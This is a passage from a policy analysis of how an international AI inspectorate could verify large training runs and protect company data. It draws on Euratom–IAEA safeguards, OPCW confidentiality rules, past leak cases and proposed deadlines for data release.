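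This gave the regional regulator a good deal of control. If the Commission's team overlooked a storeroom, the IAEA's inspectors might overlook it too. Article 14 has two exceptions. The parties can list other inspection activities in advance, and IAEA inspectors can do more than watch during a visit if they find it "essential and urgent". The second applies only if they could not otherwise achieve the purpose of the inspection and the need was unforeseeable. An inspector could use it after noticing a broken seal, but not merely because of doubts about the Commission's methods.

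The agency's duty to make its own measurements limits this dependence. Article 13 of the Protocol also gives the Commission an incentive to cooperate. It caps the IAEA's inspection effort at each plant, but only while the Commission sends its reports and carries out its own agreed inspections. If the Commission stopped reporting, it would risk losing the cap, which protects operators from more visits.

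In practice, watching the Commission's inspectors took a lot of staff. At plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as the Commission so that they could follow what each one did. At enrichment plants and plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two bodies formed joint teams. According to Mildenstein, these arrangements led to systematic duplication of routine inspections rather than less work.

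In March 1992 a working group recommended dropping both arrangements. On 28 April, Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, and the EU's energy commissioner agreed on the *New Partnership Approach*. Under its principle of "one job, one person", a task such as weighing a drum needs only one inspector, from either body, and quality checks let the other body rely on the result. The two bodies also share laboratories and training, and replace inspectors with instruments where possible. Each keeps the right to decide what it must do to reach its own conclusion.

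That last right is the one most worth copying. When inspectors check training logs, for example, the AI Office could handle the files while an international inspector chose which days' logs to check, so that the AI Office would not select the evidence.

### Disputes over unannounced and state-level inspections

The Commission and the IAEA have not settled who controls short-notice inspections. Commission inspectors must take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections, but the agency gives only 24 to 48 hours' warning. Mildenstein reports that the Commission keeps inspectors on standby and needs additional information from the IAEA for this to work. According to the Commission's safeguards report, there were 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021. IAEA inspectors performed some of the unannounced ones alone, without telling the Commission beforehand.

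Mildenstein thinks that applying "one job, one person" without any Commission involvement is legally complex and needs caution. But a regulator that has to attend every surprise visit can delay one just by having nobody available. The Additional Protocol sensibly deals with this, for the visits it covers, by letting state representatives, and Commission inspectors where appropriate, accompany the IAEA but forbidding them to delay it.

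The second dispute concerns the IAEA's *state-level concept*, under which the agency plans its inspections around an assessment of a whole state instead of separate plants. Governments have asked whether the concept has a proper legal basis and treats states equally. It also fits poorly with Euratom, because the Commission holds the safeguards powers instead of each government, and because the IAEA's plans for individual states are internal documents. Mildenstein believes the concept and the partnership can coexist, although the two bodies will have to reconsider some arrangements.

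An AI inspectorate that assessed each country separately could miss a reportable run. If the company divided the example run equally among data centres in four countries, each country would host about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the treaty's reporting threshold of 10^26. The AI Office could add the four parts together, which is a good reason to keep a regional regulator in the chain despite its opportunities to interfere.

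### A draft treaty with less filtering

Scher and colleagues wrote their 2025 draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from superintelligent AI. They assume that the United States and China will not trust a central body to tell them what it has found, so the draft limits how much that body can filter.

Under Scher and colleagues' Article IV, a state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP to the treaty's technical body before it begins. The technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that both can verify the runs themselves. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site and approve the run in writing. Article X lets governments use their own satellites and other intelligence methods, and forbids the parties to interfere with these methods or deliberately conceal anything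 from them.

Under the draft, the technical body can deny a training run if it does not get enough access, so companies have little to gain by withholding data. An AI company would have no reason to drag out a dispute, because it could not train while the dispute continued. The draft is far stricter than the treaty in the earlier example. It bans new training above 10^24 FLOP, and the example run would use about 310 times that much.

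But under the draft, the United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions, and either country's inspectors can withhold approval for a run. The Council also approves *challenge inspections* (visits to investigate a suspected breach), and its proactive decisions require consensus. On that wording, either country could probably block an inspection of its own data centre.

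It could also expose European companies more than the Euratom model does. The report on a run must cover all its training code and data. The technical body's staff would have supervised access, and nobody could take data off the site, but inspectors from two governments with competing companies would still be there. The draft deals with a mistrusted middleman by letting more people see the evidence, which makes a leak more likely.

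### Which refusals to allow

SEP had a good reason to refuse. The ministry that might have received the contract also approved Gasunie's sales policy, and SEP said that the ministry's officials moved between departments. An AI company would similarly have a good reason to refuse if it learned that an inspector had recently worked for a rival, that a government had used a series of inspection requests to study the company's methods, or that there had been a recent break-in at the inspectorate.

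A discretionary right to refuse a transfer also protects cheats, and inspectors can't tell a cheat's refusal from an honest one. Automatic release of listed data avoids this problem and leaves overcautious officials less to decide. But a mistake in the list would affect every company, and nobody would have the authority to stop the next transfer.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if an objection can change how inspectors get an answer but not whether they get one. If someone objects to a particular inspector, a replacement should be named within days. If someone objects to sending a document, inspectors could examine it on site. If transfers are temporarily suspended after a security breach, the AI Office could keep the data ready to send. Simple fields, such as a compute range, should be released automatically.

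The remaining hard case is a state that refuses everything. Under Article 19 of the 1973 IAEA agreement, the Board can act if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even without proof of diversion. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. This rule makes obstruction much less attractive, since a state cannot prevent a finding by destroying or withholding evidence. An AI treaty should have an equivalent rule.

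### Deadlines for the example run

Suppose an AI agreement is in force, a pool of inspectors has visas, and the company reports its compute range every week. If the AI Office has three days to check each form, the inspectorate should learn by day 39 that the example run is reportable.

The table compares what would happen if a company, a state or the regional regulator blocked the flow of data to the inspectorate. The middle column is based on the rules and court times described above, and the right-hand column describes a proposal.

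| Obstruction | With existing rules as a model | With deadlines and default release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office takes no action | No fixed end | The system sends the range on day 39 |
| Company sues on day 39 and transfer waits | First judgment around day 481 | A judge rules by day 42 |
| EU refuses on day 39 because of a security breach | Arbitrators might not all be in place by day 99 | A standing arbitrator rules by day 49 |
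| EU rejects an inspector | No fixed end under Article 9 | Another accepted inspector goes |

The date in the arbitration row comes from Article 22 of the 1973 agreement. The EU side and the IAEA each choose two arbitrators, and those four elect a fifth as chair. If either side has not chosen its arbitrators within 30 days, the Commission or the IAEA can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint them. The same applies if the four cannot agree on a chair within another 30 days. A party that used all 60 days could therefore delay a complete tribunal until after the run had ended. Article 22 also sets no deadline for the ruling. The tribunal's decisions are binding, but according to Mildenstein nobody has ever brought a safeguards dispute to one.

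If the parties appointed a standing arbitrator before any dispute arose, they would save most of that time. The agreement should also copy Article 18 of the 1973 agreement, which lets the Board demand essential and urgent action while a dispute continues. In the example, the inspectorate's board could require the company to preserve its logs and admit inspectors on day 40, and let the arbitrator settle the dispute over sending copies.

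*Default release* means that the data go out when the deadline passes unless someone has raised an objection the agreement allows. To stop a transfer, the AI Office would have to act and give its reasons. But the office can release only data it already has. If the company did not file the weekly form, the agreement could treat the run as reportable until the company proved otherwise. If the AI Office repeatedly failed to forward forms, the inspectorate could gain extra visits, following the logic of Euratom's inspection cap.

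Independent measurement would give inspectors evidence even if every form were late. Suppose they have counted the 100,000 chips themselves. By the end of day 39, those chips could have performed at most 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company had used them only for this run and claimed to be still below 10^26, its utilisation would have to average less than 30%. That is possible, but low enough to justify a visit, and the inspectors could spot it without any data from the company or the AI Office.

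Three days may be too short for the AI Office's small staff to check every figure, so default release would sometimes send the inspectorate an incorrect figure. The form should mark unchecked figures, and corrections should be as traceable as those in nuclear accounts. Inspectors could then act on the range by day 39 and revise their conclusion if the figure changed.

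## Protecting the data at the inspectorate and responding to a leak

By day 39 of the example run, the inspectorate would hold a compute range, and an inspection might add notes on the company's chips and logs. From then on, the company would depend on the inspectorate's own secrecy rules to protect this information. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states do not make or keep chemical weapons, have handled company secrets for decades.

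### The IAEA's secrecy rules

The basic duty comes from Article VII of the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, which forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work (Greco, 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). Staff also may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency. The Director General decides how staff handle classified information and can discipline those who break the rules.

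Safeguards rules from the 1960s, which appear in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), also restrict sharing inside the agency. A staff member may tell a colleague a company's secret only if the Director General has authorised that colleague to know it for safeguards work.

The Additional Protocol of the 1990s gave the agency much more information, and governments wanted better protection in return. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Japan criticised a draft in 1996 because it promised a "stringent regime" without a mechanism, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality.

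Article 15 of the IAEA's protocol with the EU states requires the agency to maintain rules on handling confidential information, on staff employment and on what happens after a breach. The Board of Governors must approve these rules and review them periodically.

Article 15 does not contain the rules themselves. The agency's Secretariat had argued that practical measures would need constant updating and should stay out of the treaty. That was sensible, since rules from 1997 would barely cover cloud storage. But the negotiators also left out several protections companies might have wanted. Spain had asked for the text to define the agency's responsibility for a leak. Germany wanted every member state to treat a breach by an agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea proposed an independent commission to monitor the system.

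The agency's early record looks good. Greco wrote in 1991 that cases of alleged staff misconduct had been few and not very significant, and in 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no violation of the secrecy duty set out in the agency's safeguards agreements. This is only moderately reassuring, because a careful spy can copy a file without leaving a trace. Greco also warned that excessive secrecy would deprive the public of the information it needs to trust the inspections.

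### Classification and access at the OPCW

The OPCW, based in The Hague, inspects civilian chemical plants as well as weapons sites. Its main secrecy rules are in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks disclosure could damage that state or the treaty. A company has no right to classify its own data and has to persuade its government to do it.

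Guidance from the OPCW (2008) describes three levels:

| Level | Effect of a leak | Example from a chemical plant | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm someone's interests | Routine confidential letters | Compute range |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Unpublished details of a production process | Safety report |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | List of customers and the amounts they bought | Training logs |

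The right-hand column is only a suggestion. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) prohibits states from using classification to hide a violation.

Staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each post has a written description of what its holder may see. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gets clearance for information about places under that state's control. As far as possible, staff store files in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Some papers stay at the site, where the company keeps them locked up for the next inspection.

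The 2008 guidance told states not to send confidential documents by email, post or courier. Instead, a diplomat would make an appointment, go to room B.12 at headquarters and hand the document over in front of two staff members. The OPCW now also has a secure electronic system. According to the OPCW (2026), in 2025 it used the system to send redacted declarations to 35 states and letters about discrepancies to 44.

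The annex requires the OPCW to give its member states the data they need to be assured of one another's compliance, including annual declarations. An AI treaty that copied this rule could send the example company's compute range to its competitors' governments. Each recipient can also mishandle the data. States made 25 errors in handling confidential information in 2023 and 10 in 2024, after training from the OPCW (OPCW, 2025).

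### Investigations and the Confidentiality Commission

The OPCW's policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the intention or the consequences. The Director-General must investigate if facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules, or if a state alleges a breach. A company has no right to start an investigation, although the investigators may consult company representatives whom a state nominates.

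During the investigation, the Director-General can suspend a suspect or withdraw access to files. If it takes longer than three months, everyone entitled to the full report except the suspects should receive a progress report explaining the delay. The final report has a full version and an edited one, to avoid repeating the leak. Former employees can receive a written censure, lose financial benefits or be barred from working at the inspectorate again.

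Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach go to the Confidentiality Commission. Companies cannot bring cases. The commission's 20 members, four from each of five world regions, serve in a personal capacity. They first try to mediate, and if that fails, the commission writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in dispute can agree in advance to accept a binding ruling.

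### Why a company might have nobody to sue

If an inspector leaked the example company's training logs, the company would probably want to sue the inspectorate. The Confidentiality Annex rules out such a suit against the OPCW, which is not liable for breaches by its staff. The IAEA has immunity from lawsuits in national courts. The IAEA's Secretariat told the protocol's negotiators that international law would govern a breach of the agency's obligations, but a state would have to bring that claim, and a government may not want to quarrel with an inspectorate over one company's losses.

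The company could try to sue the inspector instead. International officials normally have immunity for their official acts, so that a government cannot use its courts to intimidate them. The OPCW's Director-General can waive this immunity, but only for a serious breach, and only after investigators have established who was responsible and that it caused damage.

Even then, a national court would need jurisdiction. The leak might have taken place in The Hague, the company might be German, and the inspector might have gone home to a country that does not treat the leak as a crime. In 1995 an expert group of the OPCW Preparatory Commission recommended that the Commission again ask governments to study this problem. The policy still leaves both jurisdiction and compensation largely to individual states. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015) reported in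 its summary that the OPCW had protected its immunities with almost no legal conflicts, so few people have tested these rules.

A company that won its case against an inspector would have only the inspector's salary and perhaps a house to collect from, while the example run used 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

### Adams, the vaccine files and the Douma leak

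A company has a better chance of compensation if the European Commission causes the leak, because it can sue in the EU courts. Stanley Adams, the Hoffmann-La Roche informant, won such a case in *Adams v Commission* (145/83). He had asked the Commission to keep his name secret, and officials edited the documents before showing them to Roche, but Roche could still identify him from them.

The Commission then learned that Roche was trying to find its informant and considering a criminal complaint. It did not warn Adams, who had moved to Italy. The Swiss police arrested him at the border on 31 December 1974, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. The Court held the Commission liable for failing to warn him, but halved the damages because Adams had not told officials that the documents could identify him and had returned to Switzerland without asking about the risk.

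The case is a good argument for warning people about a suspected leak before it is proved. Adams could have avoided arrest by staying in Italy, but only if someone had told him in time. Officials tend to wait until they are certain, partly because a false alarm is embarrassing.

In December 2020, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, it announced that it had been hit by a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech said the attackers had accessed documents from their vaccine submission, and Moderna later reported that some of its files were also affected. The agency traced the breach to one IT application.

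In January 2021 some of the stolen files appeared online, including internal emails about the vaccines. The EMA said the thieves had altered some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Dutch police opened an investigation, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* later blamed Russian and Chinese hackers, citing unnamed sources. The agency had continued its work after the attack and recommended the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 21 December 2020, less than two weeks after announcing the attack.

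An AI inspectorate would have to prepare for altered files as well. Suppose someone stole an evaluation report, changed a test result from "failed" to "passed", and published it. If the inspectorate had kept a cryptographic fingerprint of the original, it could show that the published version had been altered, without having to release the original.

The best-documented leak at an inspectorate came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 a website published an unofficial engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma, Syria, where a chemical attack had killed dozens of people a year earlier. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blamed two former inspectors for breaches of confidentiality. One had given university professors a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but forensic analysis found Highly Protected documents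 and images on it. He had also exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal Gmail account and shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

Investigators from outside the OPCW spent about seven months on the case and interviewed 29 people. Both former inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. Afterwards the OPCW introduced more secrecy training and made staff confirm their duties every year.

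Brendan Whelan, one of the two men sanctioned, challenged his censure. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that the OPCW has to pay him compensation. Whelan (2026) says that, after six years of litigation, the International Labour Organization's tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction. Al-Bab rejects the claim by some of Whelan's supporters that rebels staged the attack.

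The inspector could appeal to a tribunal with the power to overrule the OPCW, but a company whose trade secrets had been on the USB drive could not have done so. An AI inspectorate needs a fair procedure for accused staff because some will be innocent and because a sanction that a tribunal later overturns will not deter anyone.

In January 2026 the Commission detected an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices, which may have exposed some names and phone numbers. In March it reported an attack on the cloud infrastructure behind its public websites. Neither announcement mentioned files that companies had supplied under the AI Act, but the attacks are a reminder that company data can leak from the regional regulator before reaching the inspectorate.

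### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as documents that Iranian intelligence had taken from Israel. They said the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. If the claim is true, this would be a far worse breach than the loss of a trade secret.

The evidence was weak, however. Outsiders could not reliably authenticate the documents, and Israel could have learned the names from its own spies, scientific papers or public sanctions lists. The UN Security Council had put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best-known of the murdered scientists, on such a list in 2007.

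A few days earlier, in its May 2025 report, the IAEA had itself accused Iran of collecting and analysing highly confidential agency documents, and said it had conclusive evidence. The agency did not publish that evidence, so outsiders could not check this claim either. But it was a formal finding to the Board, and it suggests that an inspected state may be more likely than an inspector to steal confidential data.

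After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iranian officials mainly cited the attacks and the agency's alleged bias, so the decision can't be attributed to the leak allegation alone. Still, a state that wants to keep inspectors out can use an accusation of leaking as a respectable excuse, and the inspectorate may be unable to disprove it without revealing more secrets. An AI agreement should therefore let an independent examiner review both sides' evidence within days, and should not let a state suspend inspections merely by alleging a leak.

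### Disclosure under public access law

Company data can also become public without anyone breaking a rule. Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident, or any company registered in the EU, can ask the Commission for a document it holds, without giving a reason. The applicant could therefore be a journalist or a competitor. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. The law covers documents the Commission received as well as those it wrote, so it would cover a letter from the inspectorate about the example run.

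Under the regulation, the Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, even if there is a competing public interest. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

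That last rule is risky for AI data, because a reader could work out a blacked-out utilisation figure from the compute total and the number of chips. Officials should therefore check each release against everything already public about the same model.

The EU courts have protected some kinds of file from disclosure more readily than others. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted a general presumption that releasing documents from a cartel file would harm commercial interests and the investigation. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), it allowed the release of a clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. It is unclear which approach would apply to the AI Office's files. The presumption seems more likely to cover files from an investigation that could lead to a fine, which resemble a cartel file, than a routine safety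 report, which resembles the clinical study report.

The drafters of an AI agreement could ask the Commission to formally classify the most sensitive documents. Under Article 9 of the regulation, the Commission may release documents in the higher classification grades only with the consent of whoever supplied them, which would be an effective form of originator control. But officials without security clearance could no longer read the documents, and the AI Office is already short of staff.

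Some disclosure is desirable too. If a model is dangerous, people who use it have a strong claim to know. A complete ban on disclosure would also prevent outsiders from judging whether the inspectorate was treating all companies alike. Publishing the inspectorate's conclusions, with figures given in broad ranges, would meet much of this need.

Regulation 1049/2001 does not bind an international inspectorate, but the inspectorate may send files to governments that have their own laws on public access to documents. If 35 governments received a declaration, as happens with some chemical declarations, its secrecy could depend on 35 sets of exceptions to those laws.

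### Why stolen AI data is harder to contain

The police can recover stolen uranium, but nobody can prove that every stolen copy of a model's weights has been deleted. Copying the example model's 3.4 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 45 minutes. Storing the weights at lower precision could cut their size to a quarter and the copying time to about 11 minutes.

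Someone who stole a model's weights could use the model immediately, given enough chips to run it. A stolen drawing of a chemical process, by contrast, is of little use without a plant, which may take years to build. Whoever stole the weights could also remove the model's safety training, so that it would answer requests the developer had taught it to refuse.

Rivalry among the inspectorate's members makes this worse. The most capable models come from a handful of companies in a few countries, and the treaty would work only if those countries belonged to the inspectorate. Their citizens would probably be among its best-qualified inspectors, since most people who understand large training runs have worked for the companies that carry them out. Without them, the inspectorate might not recognise a false log, but hiring them would let former employees of a company's rivals read its logs, and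 they might have a reason to remember what they read.

### What to keep, and who should keep it

The most effective protection is to have no central store of weights or code. Inspectors can test the model where it is, so a thief who broke into the inspectorate would find only forms and reports. The drawback is that inspectors would depend on the company or the AI Office, which could delay a visit or show them the wrong model.

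An inspectorate that holds no weights can also limit the speed of its outgoing traffic. At a total of 10 megabits per second, it could still send a short form almost instantly, but copying out 3.4 terabytes that someone had brought in against the rules would take more than a month, giving security staff time to notice. The limit would not protect a secret as short as the utilisation figure.

For the few long documents it must keep, the inspectorate could use *split custody*. It would encrypt the file and divide the key among three custodians, such as itself, the AI Office and a neutral party, so that any two could open the file together. The key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each custodian holding a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point is not enough because infinitely many lines pass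 through it. In practice the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, so that one point reveals nothing about the key.

Suppose that each custodian has a 2% chance of being hacked in a year, independently of the others. A single custodian would lose the key with a probability of 2%. With the two-of-three rule, the thief needs at least two successes, and the probability falls to

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

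Requiring all three would be safer, but any one custodian could then block access. If each were unavailable or unwilling 10% of the time, inspectors would fail to open the file on 27% of attempts, compared with about 3% under the two-of-three rule. These figures assume that the custodians are independent, which would not be true if they all bought the same security software. Split custody no longer protects a file once somebody has opened it.

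*Access logs* record who opened which file and when. They would help most if each reader received a slightly different copy, for example with small changes in spacing, so that a published page could be traced to the reader who received it. The Douma investigators had no such evidence of who sent the assessment to the website. The logs would also be sensitive, because they would show which companies the inspectors suspected. A separate office should hold them, and the inspectors' computer administrators should not be able to edit them.

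Deleting documents sooner reduces the number that could leak. If the inspectorate received 200 documents a year and kept each for five years, a thief could eventually find 1,000, compared with 200 under a one-year limit. But inspectors who later reopened a case would no longer have their evidence unless the company had to keep the original. The inspectorate could keep a digital fingerprint of each deleted document and use it to check that the company produced the same version.

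Staff rules can reduce the risk from people who have legitimate access. The OPCW's individual secrecy agreements last for the period of employment and five years afterwards, though the duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. An AI inspectorate could also ban its inspectors from working for a competing developer for two years after they leave. It would have to pay them for at least part of that time, or it would struggle to recruit people who could work elsewhere.

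Even ordinary building security is expensive. An intruder entered the OPCW's main building in December 2021. At the end of 2024, after several improvements, the organisation still needed €6 million to meet the UN's minimum standards for physical security. It also faced a high volume of sophisticated phishing emails and malware aimed at its staff. A new AI inspectorate should expect to be targeted at least as much, and should have the money for security before it receives its first file.

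The transfer agreement's capped compensation fund would partly make up for the courts' weakness. If it paid up to $100 million for a leak and the chance of one were 2% a year, the expected cost would be $2 million a year, though the members would still have to guarantee or insure the full $100 million. A payment of that size would cover less than a quarter of the $432 million the example company spent on chip time, but the fund would give every member a financial reason to keep the inspectorate secure.

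### What to do after a suspected leak

The OPCW's policy moves from investigation to interim action, a report, and sanctions or reform. That order suits an employee who has shown a document to the wrong person. A possible theft of AI data requires faster action at the beginning:

1. **Contain the leak and save the evidence, within the first hour.** Security staff disconnect the affected machines, block suspect accounts and copy the access logs. They should not wipe a machine before specialists have examined it, even if wiping it would be the quickest way to get back to work.

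2. **Warn the people at risk, within a day.** The inspectorate tells the company and the AI Office what may have leaked, even if it is not sure. The company can then change passwords or repair a security hole that the file described. If the file could identify a whistleblower, someone must warn that person directly, because the employer may be the source of the danger.

3. **Work out what a reader could learn, within three days.** The investigators list the leaked fields and combine them with information that is already public. If the leak involved personal data held by the Commission, such as engineers' names, EU law normally gives it 72 hours to notify the European Data Protection Supervisor.

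4. **Keep the inspections going by another route.** Only the affected system should stop. The AI Office can send compute ranges through a backup channel, and inspectors can read longer documents on site. Otherwise, a company that wanted to hide a training run could leak one of its own files and wait for the transfers to stop.

5. **Bring in outside investigators.** They should be able to question staff at the inspectorate, the AI Office and the company, since any of the three could be the source. Suspects should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. If the investigation takes longer than three months, the company should receive the progress report that the OPCW gives to the states concerned.

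6. **Publish an edited report.** It should explain how the leak happened and which circulating documents are false, without confirming the secrets in the genuine ones. If the investigators find no breach, the report should clear the accused by name if they want that.

7. **Decide on sanctions and compensation separately.** The head of the inspectorate disciplines the staff responsible and, in a serious case, waives their immunity so that a national court can try them. The arbitrator should be able to compensate the company before that trial ends, and even if nobody ever identifies the thief.

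8. **Change the rules and test the change.** If the leak came from a USB drive, for instance, the inspectorate could disable the ports and then ask an outside team to try to get a file out. Transfers of the affected type of document resume when that team fails, or when the fixed suspension period ends, with on-site reading as the fallback if the team has succeeded.
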